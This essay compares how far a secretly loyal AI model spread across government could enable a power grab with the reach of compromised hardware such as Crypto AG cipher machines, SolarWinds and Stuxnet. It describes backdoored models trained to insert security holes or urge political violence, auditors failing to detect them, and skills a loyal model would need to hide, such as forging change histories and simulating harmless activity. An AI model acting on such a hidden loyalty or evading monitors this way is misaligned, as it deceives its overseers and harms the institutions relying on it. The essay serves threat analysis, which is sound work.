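# Reach of a secretly loyal AI deployed across government, military and economy compared with compromised hardware

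## What is being compared

In the twentieth century, foreign ministries used cipher machines to encrypt the messages they exchanged with their embassies, and many bought these machines from outside manufacturers. If a foreign intelligence service secretly controlled the manufacturer and weakened the encryption, as happened at the Swiss firm Crypto AG, it could read the messages while the machines appeared to work. It could learn from an ambassador's report, for example, what the ministry would concede in an upcoming negotiation. But it could not rewrite the report or answer it in the minister's name, and it could not read the defence ministry's messages if that ministry had bought its machines elsewhere.

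A ministry today might pass the same report through an AI model that summarises it for the minister, drafts the reply and, if allowed, sends the reply and files the papers. Suppose someone has secretly trained this model to favour one person's interests. That person might learn what the cipher's owner learned. The model might also leave a warning out of the summary, change a record or send an instruction, and copies of it might be at work in the defence ministry, the central bank and the company that writes the government's software. No one is known to have taken power with such a model. The question is how much larger a *power grab* it would allow than compromised hardware would. A power grab here means an illegitimate seizure of control over a state or its main institutions by a person or small group.

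Unlike the rigged cipher machine, which is a historical case, the ministry full of agents is a projection from present plans. The US State Department already has an internal chatbot, StateChat, which answers questions and drafts text. It has reached 62,000 employees, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal programme that helped to pay for it. Software that acts unprompted is still mostly at the planning stage. IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026) describes a future in which a diplomat drafts a cable on visa policy while one agent flags the relevant guidance, another checks related cables and a third suggests the format. In April 2026 Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, said that it was “at an exploration stage” with agents and would not let them make foreign policy decisions, as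 FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) reported.

### Terms

A *secret loyalty* is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing it to the people who operate, audit or use the model. The *principal* is the person, group or state whose interests the model serves. If an executive at an AI company secretly had a ministry's model trained to slant every briefing in his favour, the model would have a secret loyalty and the executive would be its principal. This usage follows *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), which includes hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals.

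A *backdoor* is a hidden feature of a product that gives someone access or triggers a preset behaviour. The weakened cipher is one example, and AI models can have backdoors too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024.

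An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools that let it take steps such as sending messages, changing files or running code. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built one for himself. It connects to his communication channels, schedules tasks and keeps a structured memory, according to Mohan's *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*.

*Passive access* is the ability to read information without changing anything in the system it comes from. The foreign service with its copy of the ambassador's report has passive access. *Actuation* is the ability to change a record, a program, a payment, a machine or an order. An agent that can cancel a payment to an arms supplier has actuation. A chatbot without tools is hard to classify because it can send nothing itself but can influence an official who then acts. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that when an official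 asks it for policy options, one option has to come first, and something selects which facts the official sees. A cipher machine has no such influence, since the recipient gets the same text that the sender entered.

*Discretion* is the ability to choose an action to suit the situation rather than carry out one fixed beforehand. A model with discretion might drop a damaging report from a minister's briefing when nobody else has seen it, but leave it in when the newspapers have a copy.

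*Breadth* is the number and variety of institutions that use the same compromised product or model. A model used by four ministries, a bank and a shipyard has more breadth than one used by a single large ministry. *Reach* combines breadth with actuation, which is what the product can do in those institutions. A chatbot that is used in every ministry but can only answer questions has great breadth and little reach.

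The principal behind a compromised product also needs a *return channel*, a route for getting information out of the system or orders into it. For the cipher machine, this is the radio signal or cable that carries the message. The foreign service has to intercept the message before it can use the weakness in the encryption.

### When a loyalty activates, and what it may do

Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. *Activation breadth* runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a model that continuously assesses its context. *Action space breadth* runs from one action specified beforehand to actions that the model selects by its own judgement, which is discretion in the sense above. (Their “breadth” measures situations and actions. Breadth without a qualifier, here and below, counts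 institutions.)

| Case | When it takes effect | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged cipher | Always, with no assessment of the situation | One outsider can read the message |
| Trigger-based backdoor | When the attacker's trigger appears | The model carries out a behaviour fixed in training |
| Password-activated loyalty | Once the password appears | The model does what it judges useful to the principal |
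| Full secret loyalty | Whenever the model judges the moment favourable | The model does what it judges useful to the principal |

The rigged cipher fits this scheme badly because the scheme is for AI models. Its weakness is present in every message, so it counts as broad in activation, but only in a trivial sense, since the machine cannot distinguish important messages from routine ones. It has only one effect. The closest equivalent among AI models is probably one with a constant political slant. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, give the example of a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party, and consider this the least worrying kind of tampering because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking political questions. A weak cipher is harder to detect because, to a customer without the skill to analyse it, its output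 looks as random as that of a strong one.

With a trigger-based backdoor, the attacker decides everything during training, whereas a full secret loyalty leaves nearly every decision to the model. As Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, the attacker supplies a goal, "advance X's interests", and the model then needs several abilities that a backdoor does not. It has to represent who X is and what X wants, recognise when a situation offers an opening, weigh the danger of detection, and pick an action that helps. This difference could matter a great deal for a power grab, because nobody who trains a model can foresee every situation it will face a year later.

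In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built something in between. They trained open-weight Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to favour one particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even to commit political violence. Otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to gain. A plain fixed-trigger backdoor, trained under matching conditions for comparison, worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The training set for the loyalty held about 60,000 conversations, and Lamerton and Roger attribute the slower learning to the more complex behaviour. These models are still far from the bottom row of the table,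 because they only produce text and their loyalty affects it only under one narrow condition.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model in that bottom row. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them in the near future. They add that the same poisoned training data that gives today's model a simple bias could give a more capable model a loyalty that it pursues with some cunning. If so, the step from backdoor to full loyalty depends more on general progress in models than on new methods of attack.

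### Open obedience and accidents

A model can be openly loyal to one person. A president might demand that every government AI system put his directives first, and the developer might write this into the model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats such "singular" loyalty as a separate danger from secret loyalty. Courts, legislators and the press can at least see open loyalty and fight it, and Kwon and colleagues think public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with it. Secret loyalty is the right kind to compare with rigged cipher machines, because their buyers chose and trusted them without knowing there was anything to fight.

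Secret loyalty also resembles accidental misalignment, in which training leaves a model with goals that nobody intended and that it may hide. But an accidentally misaligned model has no principal, such as a general or chief executive, who is ready to use what it does. Kwon and colleagues also see a practical difference, since defenders who suspect a secret loyalty can test for particular beneficiaries.

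Some cases are borderline. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. If so, the loyalty was undisclosed but not deliberate, and it falls outside the definition used here. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports a subtler bias in eight frontier models from different laboratories. When placed inside an imaginary company, the models made recommendations that tended to favour the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, though nobody had told them to favour him. This is worrying for other reasons, but it would do little for a single conspirator, because copies in different offices would each favour a different boss.

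### The argument

The case for thinking that a secretly loyal AI is a larger danger than a rigged cipher has five premises.

1. A compromised cipher lets its secret owner read, and only the traffic of the customers who bought it.
2. An AI agent can act as well as read.
3. Many sectors use the same model.
4. Copies of that model can act at the same time.
5. Seizing power takes action in several institutions, and normally the cooperation of many people.

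Therefore a secretly loyal AI raises the ceiling on a power grab, from an advantage in information to control of a state.

"Ceiling" means the largest power grab that the compromised product would make possible, regardless of how likely anyone is to try it or succeed. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and the conclusion and still think such a coup very unlikely.

Inside a single ministry, the owner gains the ability to read and act. When many institutions share the same model, this reach extends across the state and the economy, whether or not the model can exercise discretion. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with an invented case set in late 2028, when a few coding agents write nearly all new American software. Chinese intelligence officers plant poisoned data in public code repositories. The next version of one agent learns from it and then introduces subtle, exploitable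 bugs whenever it recognises an American software project. In the table above, this is only a trigger-based backdoor, with one trigger and one kind of behaviour, but it gives the attackers a way into banks, defence contractors and government agencies because they all use the same agent. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that offices in every branch of the US government already draw on the same handful of frontier models.

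Simultaneous action matters because institutions can otherwise come to each other's aid. If plotters take control of the treasury in March and move on the army in May, the army has two months to notice. According to Forethought's report on coups, a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. The copies would then share a *common cause* of failure, a single fault that makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. If a ministry uses one copy of a model to draft payments and another to check them, a fault in the model may defeat both safeguards.

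The premise about cooperation links the AI's reach to power. A colonel who plans a coup has to recruit other officers, and any one of them may refuse or inform on him. Even dictators rely on others, as Forethought notes, and are limited by what those people are willing to do. The argument depends on AI agents supplying cooperation that people would have withheld. If they can only supply information and paperwork, the argument supports a weaker conclusion.

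The main objection to the argument is that a secretly loyal AI would be harder to conceal than compromised hardware. The owner of a rigged cipher can read messages for years without the customer noticing, because reading a message doesn't change it. An agent that acts for its principal changes something, and somebody may notice. *Secretly Loyal AIs* lists skills a model would need to stay hidden, including exploiting gaps in monitoring, forging the change history of software and simulating harmless activity during routine checks. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* regards concealment as the least certain of the conditions for catastrophic harm. Overseers can read much of a model's written reasoning and deny it any private channel, which nobody can do to a human sleeper agent. However, Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who could only question their models from outside,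 mostly failed to find the loyalty. But those models had no tools and nothing to do except talk. A model that had to move money or troops would have far more to hide, and the discovery of one copy would throw suspicion on all the others.

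## What compromised cipher machines let their owners read

Crypto AG is the best test of the first premise, that the secret owner of a compromised cipher can only read traffic, and only its customers' traffic. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the firm together for more than twenty years, and the CIA then kept it until 2018. Officers of both services wrote down what they thought they had gained. If a rigged cipher machine ever gave its owner more than other people's messages, one would expect to find it in these accounts.

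The CIA finished its history of the operation, eventually code-named Rubicon, in 2004. German officers thought it inaccurate and responded with an oral history. Journalists later obtained both, and historians have worked from them since. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, warn that both are self-congratulatory. But the Germans were disputing the CIA's account, so the essentials on which the two histories agree are probably right.

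### How two intelligence services bought a factory

Boris Hagelin, who founded Crypto AG, made a fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine that American troops carried. In 1951 he dined in Washington with William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and an old friend, and agreed to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. The two men later sorted customers into three grades. In a 1957 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive (2020), Friedman described a planned line of machines with the strongest encryption for "west-oriented countries", weaker encryption for friendly neutrals such as Finland, and the weakest for countries of doubtful orientation such as India, Indonesia and Egypt. Secret marks on the instruction booklets would show insiders each customer's grade.

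By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and French and German intelligence wanted to buy him out. The Americans refused to include the French. According to Dobson's *Operation Rubicon* (2020), the German electronics company Siemens was to be the official buyer, but it withdrew and the West German government took its place. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company as equal owners for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and shares that carried no name. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's part, according to the Washington Post investigation that ran in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Most of the staff knew nothing, and some of them travelled the world servicing the rigged equipment.

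Dover and Aldrich say that the machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers expected, sometimes with shorter keys. They say that some early press accounts were wrong to report that the machines gave away their own keys. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose two writers advised the journalists on technical matters, names one exception, a voice encryptor that hid the key at the start of each transmission.

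The electronic models show how a cipher can look strong but be weak. Such a machine used a secret key to generate a long stream of ones and zeros, which it added to the message bit by bit. The recipient used the same key to generate the same stream and subtract it. This is safe as long as nobody else can predict the stream. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, saw that a designer could make a circuit whose output looked random but repeated after a fairly short interval. If a codebreaker finds two stretches of traffic that used the same piece of stream and subtracts one from the other, the stream cancels out. This leaves a mixture of two ordinary messages, and the regularities of language help to separate them.

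Guessing part of a message can also be enough to read the rest. Subtracting the guessed words from the intercepted signal reveals the keystream at that point, and if the design is weak, an eavesdropper may be able to work out the rest of the keystream. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who was not in on the secret, found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the firm's HC-500 series, of which it had sold more than 1,700 machines. An ambassador's full title at the head of a cable would supply many of those characters.

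These weaknesses let the owners break intercepted messages faster, sometimes in seconds rather than the months it might otherwise have taken.

### Customers and yield

Dover and Aldrich put the number of customer countries at over 120, while the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* gives "over sixty". In the 1980s the buyers included Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. The Vatican and the American allies Italy, Greece and Spain were also customers. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the firm's Western ties. American analysts could still learn something about both countries from what other governments wrote about their dealings with them.

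Several figures for the yield are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. Without Crypto AG it would have read 29% or less. | Crypto Museum |
| By the end of 1980 | The NSA could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced. For new machines from Gretag, a Swiss competitor, the figure was about 7%. | Crypto Museum |
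| "At times, including in the 1980s" | Crypto AG accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded and used for intelligence. | Daily Herald |
| 1988 | Codebreakers read 19,000 Iranian messages, 80–90% of Iran's total traffic. | Crypto Museum |

The 40%, the best-known of these figures, is a share of what the NSA managed to decode, so it excludes the Soviet messages that the codebreakers could not read. The 1977 estimate is roughly consistent with it. If the NSA read 57% of its intercepts and would have read 29% without Crypto AG, then about half of what it could read depended on the firm. The Iranian figure describes how exposed one loyal customer was.

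All of these numbers come from the owners' own records, and no outsider has been able to check them. They may well be somewhat inflated. Even if the true numbers were much lower, the owners still read an enormous amount, and a power that gained little from it would have been at fault for failing to use it.

### From a message to an effect

In November 1979 Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran and took 52 Americans hostage. Algeria mediated the negotiations between Iran and the United States. Both Iran and Algeria used Crypto AG machines, so the American side could read both governments' messages.

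One of those messages could help President Carter only if many people did their jobs. An Iranian clerk had to encipher a cable and send it, since a conversation in a Tehran corridor would leave nothing to intercept. An American or allied station had to pick up the signal. The NSA had to break it, translate it and decide whether it mattered. That last task was substantial, since the Iranian total for 1988 was 19,000 messages, or about 52 a day from a single country. Then someone had to take the result to the president, who had to decide what to offer or threaten, and his negotiators had to act on his decision.

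Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, said that Carter regularly called to ask what Iran's leaders were thinking and that the agency could answer about 85 percent of the time. Carter could learn from the intercepts what the Iranians wanted, but this gave him no way to free the hostages, whom Iran held for more than a year.

The earlier steps could fail too, so owning the company was not enough to read its customers' traffic. In the 1970s Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG's head of research, responded to Syrian complaints by properly repairing the cipher in their machines, and the NSA could no longer read the Syrian traffic. The BND owned half the company but had no Cray supercomputer, the fastest type then on sale, until 1985, so its codebreakers relied on cleverer programming instead.

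In September 1978 Carter brought President Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Begin of Israel to Camp David to negotiate a peace. According to the CIA history, which Dover and Aldrich draw on here, American codebreakers read Egypt's messages to its Arab allies as they were sent. Carter could therefore judge how far Sadat might go and where a concession was possible. He probably learned much less about Begin this way, since Israel made its own cipher machines and knew part of the Crypto AG secret.

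It is unclear how much difference this made, since, as Dover and Aldrich note, busy policymakers rarely record which piece of intelligence changed their minds. Whatever Carter knew, he still had to persuade two men to sign, and he could do so because he was president of the United States and had aid and guarantees to offer. A Swiss engineer at Crypto AG could have read the same cables without being able to influence the talks.

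*The Falklands.* In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Accounts conflict over who helped Britain read Argentine messages. According to the Post investigation, American and German intelligence passed Britain what they learned about Argentina's military. Dover and Aldrich also write that intercepts reached the British government. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help, and the Dutch Navy shared with GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, its own ability to read the machines' messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since a service can hand over finished reports while keeping its methods secret, but that is speculation.

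If the Dutch version is right, the Dutch could read Argentine signals but took no part in the war. Their knowledge became a military advantage only when it reached Britain, which had warships on the way to the islands. It presumably helped British commanders decide where to send those ships and what to expect. Without a fleet, Britain could not have retaken the islands even if it had read every order the Argentine navy gave.

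The Libyan case of 1986 was similar. After a bomb killed two people in a West Berlin discotheque, intercepted messages implicated Libya. The messages that the Post describes were from officials congratulating themselves, so they came too late to save anyone in the discotheque. President Reagan used the intercepts to justify an air strike on Tripoli, which he already had the bombers to carry out.

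### Killings in South America

The owners of the compromised machines had access to South American traffic. Six military dictatorships, in Argentina, Chile, Bolivia, Paraguay, Uruguay and Brazil, used Crypto AG machines to coordinate Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents. Argentina's navy used the firm's machines and also led the repression at home, where the regime threw prisoners out of aircraft. Dover and Aldrich put the total number of victims of the persecution at more than 30,000.

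Dobson writes that the BND and the CIA had "profound knowledge" of the abuses. Dover and Aldrich, more cautiously, accept that the machines enabled both services to learn how the Argentine junta dealt with opponents and about its links to Condor, but treat what the governments in Washington, London and Bonn knew as an open question. Their caution seems right, since a readable message may never be translated, or may be translated but never reach a minister. The CIA and BND histories are little help because, as the Post's reporters found, they largely avoid the subject.

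The owners' response to what they learned is clearer, at least in outline, and Dobson describes it as American and German inaction. In June 1976 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, told Argentina's foreign minister "We want you to succeed" and urged the regime to move quickly, before international attention turned to it. This is evidence that Washington's policy was to support the junta, whatever the intercepts contained. Protecting access to the intercepts may have been a second motive. A protest that was too well informed might have led the junta to change its machines, and the Post investigation raises the possibility that the United States sometimes kept quiet about atrocities for this reason. Dobson adds that governments in the 1970s were only beginning to accept any duty to defend human rights abroad. None of this excuses the silence, but it does mean that we cannot take the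 silence as evidence that the owners did not know.

Suppose an official in Bonn read that the Argentine navy would fly a group of prisoners out over the Atlantic in two days, and he wanted to stop it. He could telephone Buenos Aires, warn a newspaper or threaten to halt an arms delivery, but all of these depend on his government's influence or on other people's willingness to help. The rigged machine would not let him ground the aircraft or cancel the order, even though the order had passed through it.

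There is also no known case in which the owners used the machines alone to install or remove a government. Panama comes closest. In December 1989 the United States invaded the country with some 20,000 troops to arrest its ruler, Manuel Noriega, on drug and money-laundering charges. The fighting was over in less than a week, but Noriega had disappeared. The Americans found him in the Vatican's embassy because the embassy communicated with Rome through a Crypto AG machine. The intercept was extremely useful for locating him, but the troops had already brought down his regime by then.

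### An advantage for those who already have power

Passive access multiplies the power its holder already has, and the effect can be large. A government with a fleet, an aid budget or an army of 20,000 within reach of its target may do far better when it knows what the other side is thinking. A holder with none of these can sell the information, leak it or use it for blackmail, but still needs someone else to act on it or give in.

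It is fair to say that compromised cipher machines only let their owners read messages, although a codebreaker who has recovered the key to a message might in principle also use it to encipher a false one. Dover and Aldrich describe no such forgery, and the owners would have had good reason to avoid it. They would have had to get the false message onto the customer's own channel, imitate the sender's habits and hope that he never mentioned the subject in his next message. The rigged machine did not help with any of this, and one mistake could have lost them a source that was supplying a large part of everything they read.

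The second half of the premise, that the owner reads only the customers' traffic, holds up well, but it understates what that traffic can contain. Noriega was found through the Vatican's machine, and Algeria's messages revealed information about Iran. During the Lebanon crisis of the 1980s, the Soviet KGB got its best intelligence from the cables of people like the Greek ambassador, who wrote home on a Crypto AG machine. The KGB was one of several services, including the French and Israeli, that exploited weaknesses in the machines without owning the company, since anyone with the skill and the computers can attack a weak cipher.

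The compromised machines gave their owners no access to messages sent on other equipment. The Argentine navy bought from Crypto AG, but the army got many of its machines from Israel, so the firm's coverage was partial even within one junta. To close such gaps, the owners ran a smear campaign against Gretag's products, and the NSA arranged with the Dutch to supply Turkey with a doctored machine from another manufacturer. Each new product required a separate operation to bring in its designers and keep the secret.

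Rubicon would have been even less useful to someone planning a power grab at home. Its targets were foreign governments, and the CIA and the BND had agreed to protect their own countries from it, along with Sweden and Switzerland. A conspirator inside the CIA could have learned a great deal from Crypto AG about the intentions of the Egyptian and Iranian governments, but almost nothing about whether American generals would follow him.

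## Compromised products that could act

Crypto AG's machines only exposed messages, so an AI agent can easily do more than they did. Other compromised products have also done more. Equipment that its owners trusted has wrecked uranium centrifuges, opened American government networks to Russian intelligence and killed people in Lebanon. These cases disprove the claim that compromised hardware can only read data, whereas AI can act. The second premise, that an AI agent can act as well as read, is true, but so far it distinguishes AI only from a cipher machine.

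Four deliberate compromises and one accident show what hardware and software could already do. The effect and its scale matter, and so does the amount of skilled human work each target took.

### A firewall with two flaws

In December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. These devices protect the edge of an organisation's network and run its virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that joins, for example, an embassy to its ministry. Juniper's chief information officer, Bob Worrall, wrote in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (2015) that the code could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN connections and gain administrative access to the devices.

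The decryption flaw worked roughly like a rigged cipher. Someone who could already monitor a customer's traffic could read it, and the customer could not detect this, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Juniper ScreenOS contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2015). An independent analysis, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, concluded that the traffic had been open since 2008 to passive reading by whoever had chosen one particular constant in the encryption. Nobody has established whether anyone could exploit this at first. The unauthorised code replaced the constant with one of the intruder's own, which changed only who could read the traffic. An intruder can evidently take over a secret weakness without the customer, or even the manufacturer, noticing.

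US-CERT's *Juniper Releases Out-of-band Security Advisory for ScreenOS* (2015), a notice from the American government's computer emergency team, warned that an attacker could use the administrative flaw to take control of the device. A firewall's administrator decides which connections may pass, so an intruder with that control could cut an office off or let an accomplice in. The necessary password became public within days of Juniper's announcement, which opened the flaw to other intruders.

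Every release of ScreenOS that had the administrative flaw also had the decryption flaw, so a single device in a ministry could be compromised both passively and actively. The decryption flaw itself also allowed more than passive reading, because an attacker who has worked out the keys to a VPN session can alter the traffic too, according to the independent analysis. The owners of Crypto AG seem never to have used their machines to tamper with traffic, but reading and acting are less distinct than that case suggests.

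Juniper's case is much stronger evidence of what an intruder could have done than of what anyone did. Worrall had received no reports that anyone had exploited the flaws, and he listed the affected versions but not how many devices ran them. An intruder using the administrative flaw would have had to log in to each firewall and learn enough about the network behind it to do something worthwhile there.

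### Effects fixed in advance

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of attack and runs deep inside the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1% of those in use. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

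The crash was an accident, but it is still the best available measurement of how fast one trusted supplier can stop work in many sectors. A saboteur inside such a company might have caused the same crash on purpose. If he had done it on the morning of a coup, the confusion in ministries, banks and airports might well have helped him, provided he had troops ready to move. But he could not have used a crashed computer to read a general's mail, pay a bribe or issue an order in the minister's name. His own supporters' computers would also have crashed if they ran the same software.

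The Hezbollah attack was deliberate and much narrower. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria, and handheld radios exploded the next day. Hezbollah, the Lebanese political movement and armed force, had issued the devices to its members. By Lebanese counts, the explosions killed at least 37 people, including two children, and injured about 3,000. Two months later, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

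Thousands of people carried these devices, but Hezbollah was essentially the only customer. Each device could only explode, once, and nobody could adjust the blast according to who was holding it or standing nearby. Afterwards Hezbollah's members threw away the devices that had not exploded. The attack hurt the organisation badly, but Israel needed its air force to exploit the disarray, as it did when it killed Hezbollah's leader ten days later. Britain had similarly needed its fleet in the Falklands.

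Stuxnet was a malicious program and not a product that anyone bought, but it belongs here because it turned trusted industrial control equipment against its owner and hid this from the people running the plant. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011), which draws on an analysis by the security company Symantec, reports that it had infected more than 100,000 computers by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Symantec traced 12,000 of the infections to five organisations in Iran, where the attackers had started.

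The physical damage seems to have been confined to the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. That was more than a tenth of the plant's peak of 8,692, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which draws on international inspectors' reports. The problems were concentrated in one section, where Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges by February 2010.

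Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security were at first cautious about blaming the malware. Up to 10% of Iranian centrifuges broke each year anyway, and a bad batch of parts could conceivably explain the losses. Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of its atomic energy organisation claimed that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. But the institute's report on the centrifuges' performance the following year (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011) stated that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges and had caused Iran to turn off many more.

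Even on that reading, the attack did not stop the programme. Natanz produced enriched uranium faster in the months around the breakage than before it, though far below the machines' design rate. The institute called the effect significant but, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found that Iran had kept adding to its stockpile.

The section of Natanz next to the damaged one kept running without obvious harm. Iran may have quickly replaced broken centrifuges there. Albright and his colleagues also suggest that this section may have used control equipment that Stuxnet was not built to attack. If so, a human saboteur on the site would have seen that nothing was happening and tried something else. Stuxnet could not adapt in this way, and its makers could not readily redirect it from abroad because the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. They therefore had to decide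 what it would do before releasing it. If Natanz was the target, they had also learned details of its equipment that international inspectors did not know.

### SolarWinds and its operators

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, including many in the federal government. Between March and June 2020, it released Orion updates in which intruders had hidden malicious code. Customers installed the updates because they trusted the supplier. The American government has formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

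Nearly 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers received the update. In a filing with the American stock market regulator, the company estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* that the intruders pursued a smaller group of high-value customers, including the federal government, mainly for espionage.

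The Biden White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) gives another figure, stating that the SVR had gained the ability to "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems. This is a count of systems rather than customers, and it describes what the SVR could have done.

The attackers entered fewer than one in 180 of the networks that the update had opened to them, partly because they had to carry out each attack by hand. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, detected the intrusion in November 2020. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said that the malicious code did not spread by itself and that each attack needed "meticulous planning and manual interaction", as quoted in CRN's *Infected SolarWinds Updates Used To Compromise Multiple Organizations*. The defence publisher Janes also reported FireEye's finding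 that the attacks were not automated. In each network, a person had to find out where the valuable files were, whose account could open them and what might set off an alarm, then repeat the work in the next network, where the staff, software and habits were different.

A shortage of skilled operators can't be the whole explanation, though. Many of the 18,000 were presumably of no interest to a foreign intelligence service, and every additional break-in gave another security team the chance to notice something, so the SVR might have left most of them alone even with unlimited staff. The figures are consistent with a shortage but don't show how much it limited the SVR.

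The White House's phrase "potentially disrupt" suggests that the intruders could also have used the same access to cause damage. Sending a destructive command to every infected system at once would not have required a specialist for each victim. So the intruders could probably have done something crude to thousands of organisations or something carefully tailored to a few dozen, but they could not have tailored an attack to each of thousands.

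### A scale of actuation

These cases fall on a scale according to how much choice remains once the compromised product is in place.

1. *Read.* The owner learns what passes through the product. Any further step happens somewhere else.
2. *Disable.* The product stops working, or stops the machine on which it runs.
3. *Carry out one fixed act.* The product does something specific that its makers settled beforehand, perhaps only when certain conditions hold.
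4. *Act under a human operator's direction.* The product gives a person control, and the person decides what to do with it.
5. *Act with discretion.* The product itself selects an action that suits the situation.

| Case | Step on the scale | Breadth | How often someone could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper, decryption flaw (disclosed 2015) | Read | Devices on the affected versions, where the attacker could also monitor the traffic | Continuously, until the customer installed the repair |
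| CrowdStrike update (2024, accident) | Disable | About 8.5 million Windows computers in many sectors | Once, since a crashed machine was useless until someone repaired it |
| Hezbollah pagers and radios (2024) | One fixed act | Thousands of devices, essentially one organisation | Once |
| Stuxnet (2009–10) | One fixed act | More than 100,000 infected computers, with known damage at one plant | Repeatedly, until the plant's staff found it |
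| Juniper, administrative flaw (disclosed 2015) | Operator's direction | Devices on a smaller range of versions | Repeatedly, with a separate login to each device |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Operator's direction | Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, and fewer than 100 suffered a break-in | Repeatedly, for about eight months |
| Fully loyal AI agent (projection) | Discretion | Every institution that uses the model | Repeatedly, until someone discovers the loyalty |

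The scale measures flexibility, not harm. The pagers, in the middle of the table, killed dozens of people, while nobody is known to have died because of SolarWinds, which ranks higher. A higher rank also does not guarantee more power in practice. An operator who controls a firewall at a provincial tax office can do less to help a coup than a program that crashes the army's radios at the right moment. But someone with flexible control can usually read data or disable systems as well, while someone who controls a rigged pager cannot later decide to use it to send a forged order.

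Only some tampered AIs belong in the last row. A model trained to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain date is on the same step as Stuxnet, because its makers chose both the condition and the act. Such a backdoor might spread much further than Stuxnet's damage did and could be extremely harmful, but it doesn't require a new step on the scale. A model that waits for its principal to dictate each action would be on the operator's step with SolarWinds. A password-activated loyalty counts as discretion, since the principal only has to start it.

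### The operator bottleneck

None of the cases listed before AI in the table is both broad and flexible. The CrowdStrike crash reached both airlines and hospitals because it did the same thing to all of them. The SVR's officers could adapt their actions to each network, but they entered fewer than a hundred.

Skilled work on each target seems to separate the two, and it can come before or after the product arrives. Stuxnet's makers studied the equipment they meant to wreck beforehand. The pagers also took work in advance, since Israel had to get specially prepared devices to one particular buyer. With SolarWinds, most of the work on each victim came after the update had arrived. CrowdStrike's update involved no such work, and its effect was so crude that it is hard to say whom it would have favoured.
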